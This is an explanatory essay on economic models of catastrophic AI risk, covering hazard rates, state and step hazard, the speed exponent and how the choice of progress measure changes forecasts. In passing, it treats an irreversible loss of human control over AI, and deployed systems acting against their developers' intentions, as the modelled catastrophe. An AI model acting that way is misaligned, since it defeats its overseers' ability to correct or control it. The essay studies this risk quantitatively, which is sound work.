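# Which measure of AI progress should drive models of catastrophic hazard

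## Hazard rates, cumulative risk and measures of progress

Mathematical models of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) describe how the chance of a disaster changes as AI systems improve. Economists and forecasters use them to study how much danger a given course of development carries and whether a slower pace would reduce it. The disaster differs from model to model. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), it is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), it is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Both models contain a progress variable, which is a quantity that represents how advanced the technology is, and a rule that converts it into a level of danger.

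The choice of progress measure can change the forecast. In a hypothetical example, two analysts both think that today's best AI systems carry a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per month, and that this chance grows in proportion to how advanced AI is. One measures progress by the computation used to train a model, the other by the length of the tasks a model can complete. If training computation quadruples while task length grows eightfold, the first analyst puts the monthly risk at 0.4 percent and the second at 0.8 percent.

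The two analysts never really agreed, since "in proportion to computation" and "in proportion to task length" are different claims about the world. The phrase "how advanced AI is" hides the difference, so both may have chosen a measure without noticing.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder then named Open Philanthropy, forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The report treated the history of AI research as a series of failed trials, each with the same unknown chance of success, and estimated the probability of a success by the end of 2036. That estimate depended on what counted as a trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) sets out the three definitions that Davidson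 tried: a calendar year, a 1 percent rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and a 1 percent rise in the most computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. The central estimates were 4, 8 and 15 percent, respectively.

Davidson could derive the starting odds for the second and third definitions from those for calendar years, so the spread does not require three separate judgments about how hard AGI is. Much of it arises because Davidson expected researcher numbers and computation to grow quickly, which puts more trials in the same fifteen years. Part of the jump to 15 percent arises because the computation-based estimate gives half its weight to starting the trials later, when enough computation to run a human brain first became affordable. Davidson was forecasting the arrival of AGI rather than a catastrophe, but both kinds of model use the chance that an event happens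 at a given point if it has not happened before.

### From a monthly chance to a probability

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens at a given moment, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period, or the area under its curve. The probability that the catastrophe happens during the period is 1 − e^(−H).

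In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and so a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's 1 percent applies only if the world has survived the earlier months. Gan also reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 1 percent a month as an example of a cap on the existential risk that each leading AI company may run.

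The gap between H and the probability becomes large at higher levels of danger. The same group's worked example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent over a year and a half of unrestrained, rapid AI development. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, or an average hazard rate of 7.7 percent a month. A second identical period would bring H to 2.77 and the probability to 94 percent. The main reason for working with H is that cumulative hazards, unlike probabilities, add up from one period to the next.

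Converting cumulative hazard to probability also affects how large a disagreement looks. If the two analysts above hold their hazard rates fixed for a year, they get cumulative hazards of 0.048 and 0.096, and probabilities of 4.7 and 9.2 percent, which still differ by nearly a factor of two. With cumulative hazards of 3 and 6, the probabilities are 95 and 99.8 percent, so the analysts would seem to agree even though their hazards still differ by a factor of two.

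Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that, over an unlimited future, survival has a positive probability only if H stays finite. A constant hazard rate above zero, however low, makes catastrophe certain eventually.

### State hazard and step hazard

Danger can build up in two ways. State hazard is danger that accrues for each month spent in a given condition. Every month that a family lives in a house with faulty wiring adds some chance of a fire, and two months add about twice as much as one. Step hazard is danger that accrues from moving to a new condition. An electrician who replaces the wiring risks electrocution, but that risk comes from the work itself and would be much the same whether the job took two days or four.

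Nick Bostrom drew the distinction between state and step hazards in *Superintelligence* (2014), though Pablo notes a few earlier mentions in the encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk*, last edited in 2024. Some authors write "state risk" and "step risk", or "transition risk" for the latter. The standard example of a state hazard is an asteroid strike, whose cumulative probability rises with every year humanity goes without a defence. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner classify knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons as a state hazard and work in a frontier virology laboratory as a step hazard.

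Authors differ on whether AI is a state risk or a step risk. The encyclopedia entry calls AI perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) agrees, arguing that the danger comes in one spike when someone first creates a superintelligent system. After the spike, either the catastrophe has happened or the new system can prevent all others. Gan's model includes both state and step hazard. State hazard accrues per month because a deployed system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it is in use. Training a stronger system adds step hazard per unit of capability gained, because nobody yet knows the new system's properties. Treating AI purely as a step risk fits a single decisive invention. If AI instead advances through a series of ever stronger systems, each in use for months before the next one arrives, a model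 seems to need both kinds of hazard.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which builds on the same model as Gan's paper, keeps this accounting. As a formula it reads:

hazard rate = h(F) + k(F) × (speed at which F rises)

Here F is the level of capability, h(F) is the state hazard at that level, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of F. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 could come from twelve months with a system whose state hazard is 1 percent a month, or from one advance whose step hazard totals 0.12, whether the advance takes three months or thirty. The effect of speed on total risk therefore depends on the relative size of the formula's two terms.

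### What a progress variable does in a model

A progress variable determines the level of hazard. Analysts extrapolate it to estimate future hazard, and policies speed it up or slow it down.

The analyst needs a function that relates the chosen measure of progress to the hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate as δ(A), where A is the level of technology. The hazard rate need not always rise with A. For example, progress might first raise it by spreading the ability to engineer pathogens, then lower it by making rapid vaccine development possible.

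The second job needs a record of past values and some reason to think that the trend will continue. Costa's audit of the public evidence on AI progress, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), lists what a dated forecast requires: a clearly defined target, a threshold that counts as reaching it, and a "progression axis" along which the forecaster moves forward. The progress variable's second job is to serve as this axis.

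In its third role, the variable must be something a government or company can act on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use A in all three roles. In their model, A determines the hazard and grows along a given path, and they ask what happens when someone moves it along that path faster.

Gan divides the work. The hazard depends on capability F, an index that runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the policies act on compute, the usual short name for computing power, by changing the share that a company gives to research on stronger systems. An equation connects the two:

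speed at which F rises = φ(F) × (research compute)^ε

The term φ(F) stands for how much the company's current AI helps with the research. In Gan's numerical scenario, ε is one half, so quadrupling the research compute doubles the speed.

During a pause in Gan's model, capability stays constant while the company's stock of compute keeps growing. An analyst who used compute to set the level of hazard would show danger rising throughout the pause, although the monthly danger does not rise under Gan's equations. A variable that is useful as a policy lever can therefore be a poor measure of hazard. Gan's F, by contrast, is hard to measure. Verbal descriptions define the two ends of its scale, so anyone who wants its value for an actual system has to tie it to something countable.

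### Five candidates

The usual candidates are five countable quantities that lie along a causal path from AI's inputs, through its capabilities, to its effects on the world.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes this total from the rate at which a machine computes, measured in FLOP per second, which people often write almost identically. A machine that performs 10^15 operations per second performs 8.64 × 10^19 in a day and would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that a 2025 California law counts a general-purpose model as a "frontier model" if its training compute exceeds 10^26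 FLOP.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It is a unitless ratio to a base year. If a result that once took 10^24 FLOP now takes half as much, efficiency has doubled. Multiplying training compute by this ratio gives effective compute. Efficiency is mostly an input measure, but calculating it requires choosing a test of performance, so it also depends on the next stage of the path.

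A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time. A benchmark frontier is the best score any system has reached by each date. The unit may be the percentage of tasks solved, points on a capability index (a single score fitted to results on many benchmarks), or working time, which is the measure the second analyst had in mind. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. Definitions of the frontier also differ. The California law defines it by compute, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. Which systems to watch can therefore depend on which measure is chosen first.

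Dangerous-capability evaluations also measure abilities, but only those that could contribute to a disaster. Testers check whether a model can do a specific harmful thing, such as break into a computer network, or help a person do it. The result may be a success rate, the difference between what people manage with and without the model, or a judgement about whether the model crosses some threshold. As an example of such a judgement, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

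Economic output, the value of the goods and services an economy produces, is at the far end, among the effects. It is usually measured in inflation-adjusted currency per year. In the policy part of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the level of technology, A, equal to the highest consumption it makes feasible, which makes A an economic quantity. Narrower measures count only what AI itself contributes, such as the revenue of the companies that sell it.

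Each stage only partly determines the next. A trained model can solve harder problems when its operator gives it more compute per answer, so its abilities depend on more than its training compute. Likewise, a highly capable model adds nothing to economic output if nobody uses it.

Moving from one measure to another therefore requires evidence on systems with both measures recorded, and the two analysts have little of it. Costa collected the public record on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a 50 percent time horizon published by METR. All 35 downloadable models had a compute estimate but no METR horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate.

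## How the speed of progress enters cumulative risk

Even if the two analysts agree on a progress variable and on the hazard rate at each of its levels, they may still disagree about whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. In their December 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner address this question with a model that at first leaves out policy. The hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on the level of technology, A, and is above zero at every level. A rises without limit. It covers all of a civilization's technology, including vaccines and weapons, so AI is only one part of it.

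### Adding up danger by level

Since A only ever rises, the world passes through each level once, so an analyst can calculate cumulative hazard by summing over levels instead of over time. If technology rises at speed v, the world needs dA/v years to cross a small stretch of length dA, and that stretch contributes δ(A) × dA/v. Adding up all the stretches gives

H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A) / v(A)] dA

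where v(A) is the speed of progress at level A.

In the second integral, speed appears only as a divisor. Doubling the speed over some range of levels halves the time the world spends there, which halves the danger from that range and doesn't change the danger from the others. In this model, acceleration can therefore lower H, or leave it unchanged if H is infinite, but can never raise it.

Faster progress can reduce the total cumulative hazard and still look more dangerous to people living through it. Suppose a world takes ten years to cross a fairly safe range of levels, with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, and ten more to cross a dangerous range at 1 percent a year, after which the danger is over. The cumulative hazard is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11, and at double speed it would be 0.055. But the faster world enters the dangerous range after only five years. By the end of year ten it has accumulated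 its whole 0.055, while the slower world has accumulated 0.01. Anyone comparing the two worlds at that point would conclude that speed had made things more than five times as dangerous.

Whether faster or slower progress is better can thus depend on the length of the period studied. In this model, someone who cares mainly about the next decade may have reason to go slower, while someone who cares about the far future has reason to go faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. In an online discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader asked why many of the graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk mostly look 20 to 100 years ahead.

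If technology runs ahead of its old path for a few years and then drops back, the effect on H depends on whether the temporary levels of technology are more dangerous than the ones they replaced. A lasting jump removes the hazard of the skipped years from H. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and is growing by 2 percent a year. Leaping ten years ahead removes about 0.011 from H and raises the probability of long-run survival from roughly 65 to 65.7 percent. The gain is small because most of the danger in that example lies more than ten years ahead.

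If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and crossing a limited range of levels faster does not help, but a permanent acceleration might. For example, if the hazard rate is 0.1/A a year, and A starts at 1 and rises by one unit a year, the hazard rate falls toward zero, but so slowly that H grows without limit. If A instead equals (1 + t)² after t years, H adds up to only 0.1, and the probability of catastrophe is 9.5 percent.

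### Stopping and pausing

Permanent stagnation, the extreme case of slowing down, fixes the hazard rate at its current value, and any constant rate above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but humanity would live through the nuclear standoffs and dangerous biotechnology of the following century again. If this happened enough times, they argue, it would presumably end in catastrophe at least once.

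An eventual catastrophe can still be a long way off. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, the probability of catastrophe is 9.5 percent after a century and reaches one half only after 693 years. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, acceleration can also shorten a civilization's life expectancy when catastrophe is certain either way. A civilization that stays at 0.1 percent a year lasts a thousand years on average, while one that advances quickly to a level where the hazard rate is 1 percent forever lasts about a hundred. The probability of an eventual catastrophe is 100 percent in both cases, so H alone is not enough to measure the loss of life expectancy on the faster path.

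A pause is temporary stagnation, and how much hazard it adds depends on when it happens. In Gan's scenario, the AI at the start of the period of rapid development has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so pausing for a year at that point adds at most 0.028 to cumulative hazard. By the end of the period, 18 months later, the state hazard on the unregulated path is about 0.6 a month. Pausing for one month then would add about twenty times as much as the year-long pause at the start, not counting any protection from safety research done in the meantime.

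### When the advance itself is dangerous

So far all the danger has come from being at a level. To include step hazard, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress as well. Without policy, their formula is

δ = c × A^α × v^ζ

The constant c sets the overall scale of the hazard rate, and α determines whether it grows or shrinks as technology advances. The speed exponent, ζ (zeta), determines how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed. At ζ = 0, speed has no effect, so the model reduces to pure state hazard. At ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate, and at ζ = 2 it quadruples it.

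Faster progress also shortens the exposure, so the analyst again has to divide by v:

H = ∫ c × A^α × v^(ζ−1) dA

The exponent on v is now ζ − 1. If ζ is below 1, acceleration lowers cumulative hazard, because the time saved outweighs the higher hazard rate. If ζ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel. If ζ is above 1, acceleration raises cumulative hazard. α affects how much danger each level contributes but does not change the threshold at ζ = 1.

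For example, let the world make ten units of progress, with c = 0.01 and α = 0. At one unit a year, the hazard rate is 0.01 a year for ten years whatever the value of ζ, so H is 0.10 and the probability of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. Doubling the speed cuts the journey to five years, with these results:

| Speed exponent ζ | Hazard rate per year | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
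| 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 18.1% |

We can interpret ζ by treating each unit of progress as an experiment. At ζ = 1, an experiment carries the same risk however many others are running. When ζ is above 1, running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another, and when ζ is below 1, it is less dangerous.

The Stanford economist Chad Jones built what he called a "Russian roulette" model of technological development in 2016, and a related model of AI risk in 2024. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that both amount to ζ = 1 with α = −1, so that the hazard rate is c × v/A. Equal proportional increases in technology then carry equal hazard. With c = 0.01, every doubling of A adds about 0.007 to H, whether it takes five years or fifty. Similarly, the risk in Russian roulette depends on how many times the player pulls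 the trigger, not how quickly. Nick Bostrom expressed much the same intuition in 2019 when he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of them potentially destructive.

Stopping does give protection in Jones's model, because only further steps in technology add hazard. If people value extra consumption little enough once they are rich, it is best to halt technology at some finite level. How fast the world reaches that level does not affect the total risk.

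Under pure step hazard, stopping and slowing can have opposite effects. Suppose ζ is one half in the ten-unit example. At a hundredth of the original speed, the journey takes a thousand years and H rises from 0.10 to 1.0. At zero speed, H is zero. The difference arises because the figure of 1.0 assumes that the world will complete all ten units, however long they take. Over the first ten years alone, H reaches only 0.01 at the slower speed, a tenth of its value at the original speed. In this case, safety justifies a very slow pace only if progress eventually stops or if only the next few decades matter.

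### The speed that minimizes risk

Gan's model combines both kinds of hazard, with ζ = 1 for the step hazard, so only the state hazard's total depends on speed. In Gan's scenario, the two kinds contribute equally to the unregulated path's cumulative hazard of 1.39. If the protection from safety research at each level of capability stayed the same, developing AI at half speed would double the state hazard, raising the cumulative hazard to 2.08 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 87.5 percent. Doubling the speed would lower the probability to about 65 percent. Slowing down reduces risk in Gan's model only because it gives safety researchers more time.

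With ζ above 1, a middle speed can be safest. Suppose that the world again has ten units of progress to cross, after which the danger ends. State hazard contributes 0.008 a year and step hazard, with ζ = 2, contributes 0.002 × v² a year. The crossing takes 10/v years, so

H = (10/v) × (0.008 + 0.002v²) = 0.08/v + 0.02v

At one unit a year, H is 0.10. It reaches its minimum of 0.08 at two units a year, where state hazard and step hazard contribute 0.04 each. At four, H is 0.10 again because the reduction in state hazard no longer makes up for the extra step hazard. To minimize H, a world moving at speed 1 should speed up and a world moving at speed 4 should slow down. People who advise acceleration and people who advise restraint could therefore agree on the whole model and disagree only about how fast the world is moving now.

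More generally, if H = a/v + b × v^(ζ−1), where a is the state hazard and b the step hazard of the whole crossing at speed 1, the safest speed is

v* = [a / ((ζ − 1) × b)]^(1/ζ)

for any ζ above 1. With the same a and b as before, v* is 4 for ζ = 1.5, 2 for ζ = 2 and about 1.3 for ζ = 3. The balance between the two kinds of hazard matters too. With ζ at 2, cutting the state hazard to a quarter of its value halves the safest speed. Anyone who thinks that existing AI systems are nearly harmless and that the danger lies in building the next ones should therefore favour a slower pace than someone who is already worried about the systems in use. With ζ at 1 or below and any state hazard, there is no such speed, and faster is always safer.

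In their 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner examined the two kinds of risk in separate sections and asked whether an acceleration would lower the total risk. They concluded that people who care about long-term survival should typically want to speed up technology. In the abstract of the 23 December 2025 version, they instead describe a risk-minimizing growth rate, which they call "typically positive" and possibly high. They say that faster progress below this rate involves no tradeoff between consumption and cumulative risk.

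2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, reproduces a passage from the newer version that gives the condition. Faster growth raises step hazard if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation (ζ above 1), meaning that each increase in speed adds more to the hazard rate than the one before. The risk-minimizing rate can then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM takes this as proof that slowing progress usually makes civilization less safe and that pauses do not reduce danger. That does not follow, because the risk-minimizing rate can be above zero and still below the current speed, in which case slowing toward it would make the world safer.

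### What could push the exponent above 1

Faster progress leaves developers less time to learn from one system before they build the next. Suppose each new system carries a hazard of 0.005 from flaws that waiting would not uncover, plus 0.005 divided by the number of years its developers have spent with its predecessor. At one system a year, the hazard per system is 0.01, and the total over ten systems is 0.10. At two systems a year, the second part doubles, so the hazard per system is 0.015 and the total over ten systems is 0.15. Fitting the formula to these two speeds gives a ζ of about 1.6.

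The analyst could also leave ζ at 1 and track the growth of safety knowledge separately, as Gan does. Either approach may be reasonable, but using both to represent the same learning would count the benefit of time twice.

Another possible cause is interaction between untested systems that are new at the same time. Five systems form 10 pairs and ten systems form 45, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. If some of the danger comes from combinations, such as one model exploiting a weakness that another has introduced into widely used software, ζ for that part of the danger would be near 2. If the systems fail independently, ζ stays at 1.

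Acceleration can also reduce risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that some safety measures cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases helps contain an accident at any laboratory, however many are operating, whereas protective equipment helps only the laboratory that has it. When safeguards are shared, the same spending buys society more protection if dangerous work happens all at once. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, acceleration under the optimal safety policy can lower risk even for some values of ζ above 1.

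The models do not show which forces are stronger, because Gan and Jones both assume that a step's hazard does not depend on speed, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave ζ open. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) offers some evidence of what people in the field believe. It reports interviews with 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere about AI systems that do AI research. Seventeen of the transcripts mention a fear that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

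This is a widespread worry about speed, but it is not an estimate of ζ. The same people could be worried about a state hazard that climbs quickly, or about safety research that fails to keep up, and neither requires ζ to exceed 1.

A direct estimate of ζ would need records of similar steps that developers took at different speeds. If the pace of releases doubled, ζ would be about 1 if serious incidents per month also doubled, and about 2 if they quadrupled. The effect of speed would be hard to isolate, because later systems are also more capable and have more users. The estimate would also have to rely on lesser failures and assume that the hazard of a catastrophe responds to speed in the same way.

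### Does the hazard fall toward zero?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model without policy, acceleration improves the chance of surviving indefinitely only if the danger eventually fades. They acknowledge that the model gives no reason to expect this. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, they write, accelerating it under this model would rest on the "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. The idea that humanity is in a dangerous but temporary phase is known as the time of perils. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) challenged arguments that use high estimates of existential risk to show that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit Thorstad with emphasizing that other writers had mostly asserted the time of perils without a strong defence. They defend it by arguing that richer societies will sacrifice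 more consumption for safety.

Models of AI risk can implicitly assume that the danger ends at some level of AI capability. Gan's baseline does this by counting hazard only until AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. One possible reason for the assumption is that such an AI, if still under control, could help make its successors safe.

The ten-unit crossing relied on the same assumption. Suppose the tenth level has the same state hazard as the first, 0.008 a year, and the world stops there. At speed 2, the crossing contributes 0.08 and the remaining five years of the decade add 0.04, for a total of 0.12. At speed 1 the decade's total is 0.10, and with no progress it is 0.08. The risk of the crossing at each speed is unchanged, but the safest speed over the decade is now zero instead of 2.

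### Will every level be crossed anyway?

The integral over levels has the same endpoints whatever the speed of progress. This suits comparing the arrival of a dangerous technology in 2030 with its arrival in 2040, but it leaves out the option of never reaching it. Jones's planner takes that option when halting at a finite level. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines scenarios of existential risk and economic growth under highly advanced AI. In some versions of its model, people would prefer not to develop such AI at all, according to a lecture on the economics of extinction by the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh (*Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania*, Australian Treasury, 2026).

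Slowing down can reduce the risk even at ζ = 1 if it keeps the option of stopping open. In the ten-unit example, the probability of catastrophe is 9.5 percent at any speed. If a slower pace gave a later government a one-in-five chance of recognizing the danger and stopping halfway, the probability would fall to 8.6 percent, because the remaining levels might never be crossed.

Competition makes stopping harder. Gan reports an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing. If so, a country that stops alone delays the next level by about a year, assuming the rival carries on. It is therefore fairly plausible that every level will be crossed if only one country or company decides to stop, but much less plausible under an agreement that binds all of them.

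### Do all technologies accelerate together?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result for the case without policy applies only to what they call a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate moves forward at the same pace. They note that governments can often speed up or delay particular technologies. Promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more for safety than any change in the overall speed. They also construct a case in which safeguards improve on their own schedule and accelerating the rest of technology raises risk.

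Leigh gives a reason to expect real accelerations to increase dangerous capability faster than defensive capacity. In the lecture's simple model, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defensive capacity. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build dangerous capability because it brings profits or strategic advantage. Their incentives to invest in defence are weaker, since much of the benefit goes to rivals and future generations. Leigh does not measure how far defence actually lags. The economist Philip Trammell, one of the model's creators, is still trying to understand how both the speed and the order of new technologies affect catastrophic risk, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile of him.

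The premise is especially hard to meet for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's A represents all technology, whereas a policy that gives AI companies more computing power or fewer rules advances AI first. If better AI promptly speeds up vaccine development, software security and everything else that protects people, the acceleration may be close to balanced. But some safeguards depend on clinical trials, legislation or negotiations between governments, which better AI may not speed up. Faster AI progress would then bring new dangers sooner without bringing those safeguards sooner.

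## When changing the measure changes the answer

The speed exponent and the safest speed are both defined in terms of some progress variable, and an analyst can sometimes swap that variable for another without changing the results. Suppose that training compute doubles every year and that the hazard rate is proportional to it, starting at 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rate reaches 0.2 percent after one year, 0.4 percent after two and 0.8 percent after three, and the cumulative hazard over the three years is 0.0101. A second analyst measures the same progress in doublings, as 0, 1, 2 and 3. If this analyst writes the hazard rate as 0.1 percent × 2^(number of doublings), the hazard rates and the cumulative hazard stay the same.

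### Relabelling

Relabelling means replacing one progress variable, A, with another, B = g(A), where g is smooth and strictly increasing. Each value of B corresponds to a single value of A, so the analyst can rewrite any hazard function of A as a function of B that gives the same hazard rate on every date, and therefore the same cumulative hazard.

The speed exponent, ζ, also survives. Let the hazard rate be f(A) × v_A^ζ, where v_A is the speed at which A rises. B rises at v_B = g′(A) × v_A, and substituting this gives

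δ = f(A) × v_A^ζ = [f(A) / g′(A)^ζ] × v_B^ζ

The term in brackets depends only on the level of progress, and the exponent on speed is still ζ. So if acceleration lowers cumulative hazard in one set of units, it does so in all of them. This follows from the formula but is not a published finding. Trammell and Aschenbrenner publish one special case, rewriting their hazard function for proportional increases in A, which also leaves ζ unchanged.

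The analysts also agree about which policies count as accelerations, because a policy that doubles v_A at some level also doubles v_B at that level. The safest speed converts in the same way, so a world moving at half its safest speed in units of compute is also moving at half its safest speed in doublings.

Some familiar statements about AI progress depend on the measure. Compute that doubles every year accelerates when measured in operations but grows steadily when measured in doublings. Whether later advances are more dangerous than earlier ones can also depend on what counts as an advance. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, α gives the trend in danger per unit of A, while α + ζ gives the trend per proportional increase. With ζ = 1, α = −0.5 and c = 0.01, raising A from 1 to 2 adds 0.0083 to cumulative hazard and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 0.0064, so each unit is safer than the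 last. But doubling A from 2 to 4 adds 0.0117, more than the doubling from 1 to 2, so each doubling is more dangerous than the last.

All of this requires the analyst to rewrite the hazard function whenever the measure changes, and the new measure to be a function of the old one. Modellers often meet neither condition.

### The same formula in different units

Nobody knows the true hazard function, so modellers tend to assume a simple one, such as a hazard rate proportional to the measure. The table starts from a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year and keeps it proportional to one of four measures. The growth factors are illustrative, not estimates.

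| Yearly change in the measure | Measure after two years (start = 1) | Hazard rate after two years | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3 percent | 1.06 | 0.11% a year | 0.0021 | 0.2% |
| Gains a tenth of its starting value | 1.20 | 0.12% a year | 0.0022 | 0.2% |
| Grows by a factor of 4.5 | 20.25 | 2.0% a year | 0.0128 | 1.3% |
| Grows by a factor of 10 | 100 | 10% a year | 0.0430 | 4.2% |

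The first two measures give nearly the same probability, although one compounds and the other rises in a straight line, because neither has moved far from its starting value. The other two give much higher probabilities, and the gap widens quickly. After four years, the probabilities are about 0.4, 0.5, 24 and 99 percent.

All four measures could nonetheless be accurate descriptions of the same world. If they keep to their trends, a hazard rate proportional to the measure that grows by a factor of 4.5 is also proportional to roughly the 51st power of the measure that grows by 3 percent. Few modellers would start with a 51st power, but anyone who assumes the hazard rate is proportional to the faster-growing measure has in effect assumed one for the slower-growing measure. The two forecasts differ in that exponent, and stating it explicitly would make the disagreement easier to debate.

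Step hazard raises the same difficulty. Suppose that each of the four measures contributes 0.001 of step hazard in the first year, and that the hazard per unit is fixed. In the second year the contributions are about 0.0010, 0.0010, 0.0045 and 0.010. If the hazard per doubling is fixed instead, the three measures that grow by a constant factor each contribute 0.001 again, and the difference between them disappears. This is not evidence that each doubling actually adds the same amount of danger.

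An unsuitable formula can change the conclusion about whether acceleration affects risk. Suppose that every doubling of compute carries the same danger, so that ζ is 1 and the pace makes no difference to the total risk. If compute doubles every year, the hazard rate is constant. An analyst who measures progress in raw operations, and assumes that the level of compute has no separate effect on hazard, sees speed double each year while the hazard rate stays flat. The analyst concludes that ζ is 0 and that faster progress would therefore reduce risk. The derivation above showed that changing the units leaves ζ the same, but only if the analyst also rewrites f(A) to match.

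The formula also affects the timing of the hazard. In the calibration that *Agreements Have a Clock* shares with Gan's other papers, three quarters of the cumulative hazard of 1.39 falls in the second half of the capability index. Capability rises slowly at first, so the company reaches the halfway point only in month 15 of 18. By Gan's equations, the first nine months contain about 6 percent of the hazard, which is an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. But compute doubles three times over the 18 months, so if progress is measured in doublings, the halfway point is month nine. If three quarters of the hazard fell in the second half on that scale, the first nine months would contain a quarter of it, which is a 29 percent probability. Both versions give a 75 percent probability for the whole period, but a regulator deciding whether to wait nine months would get very different estimates of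 the risk depending on which measure "the second half" refers to.

### Measures that move together until they don't

A developer can usually get more capability from the same amount of compute in a later year, because algorithms improve. The same amount of compute can therefore correspond to different levels of capability depending on the year, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

This is easy to overlook because any two measures that keep rising seem interchangeable within a single history. Each date has one value of each, so an analyst can always draw a curve that converts one into the other. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute quadruples every year, algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, and the hazard rate is proportional to effective compute, the product of the two. The hazard rate then rises eightfold a year. An analyst who records only compute will find that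 hazard rises with compute to the power of 1.5, because 4^1.5 = 8. This formula fits the past perfectly and will keep fitting as long as both trends continue.

If compute stops growing, perhaps because chips run short, the fitted formula predicts a constant hazard rate. The true rate keeps doubling every year as algorithms improve, so after three years it is eight times the prediction. The formula also underestimates the hazard from a smaller developer that uses today's algorithms with as much compute as the leader had two years ago. It predicts the leader's old hazard rate, but the correct figure is four times as high. The formula overestimates the hazard when a company suddenly quadruples its compute without better algorithms, predicting an eightfold increase when the actual increase is fourfold.

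More data from the frontier would not have prevented these mistakes, because compute and efficiency rose together there throughout. We can estimate how much each contributes only from cases where they did not rise together. Data on developers behind the frontier, and on models trained with unusually little or unusually much compute for their date, is therefore more informative than another year of frontier data.

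### Safeguards on their own schedule

Even a measure that captures capability perfectly may leave out something else that affects the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a hazard rate of

δ = A × x, where x = (1 + t)^(−2)

Here A is technology and x falls over time, for example because safety policies and tools improve independently of the technology that someone is accelerating. More advanced technology is always more dangerous, but any given level of technology becomes safer over time.

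In this example, A grows as (1 + t)^k, and the hazard rate is multiplied by 0.01 so that it starts at 1 percent a year. With k = 0.5, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 0.02, and the probability of catastrophe is about 2 percent. With k = 1.5, the hazard rate still falls toward zero, but too slowly for the cumulative hazard to be finite. The probability of catastrophe is about 17 percent after a century and 46 percent after a thousand years. It eventually approaches 100 percent, so accelerating A alone reduces the chance of indefinite survival from about 98 percent to zero.

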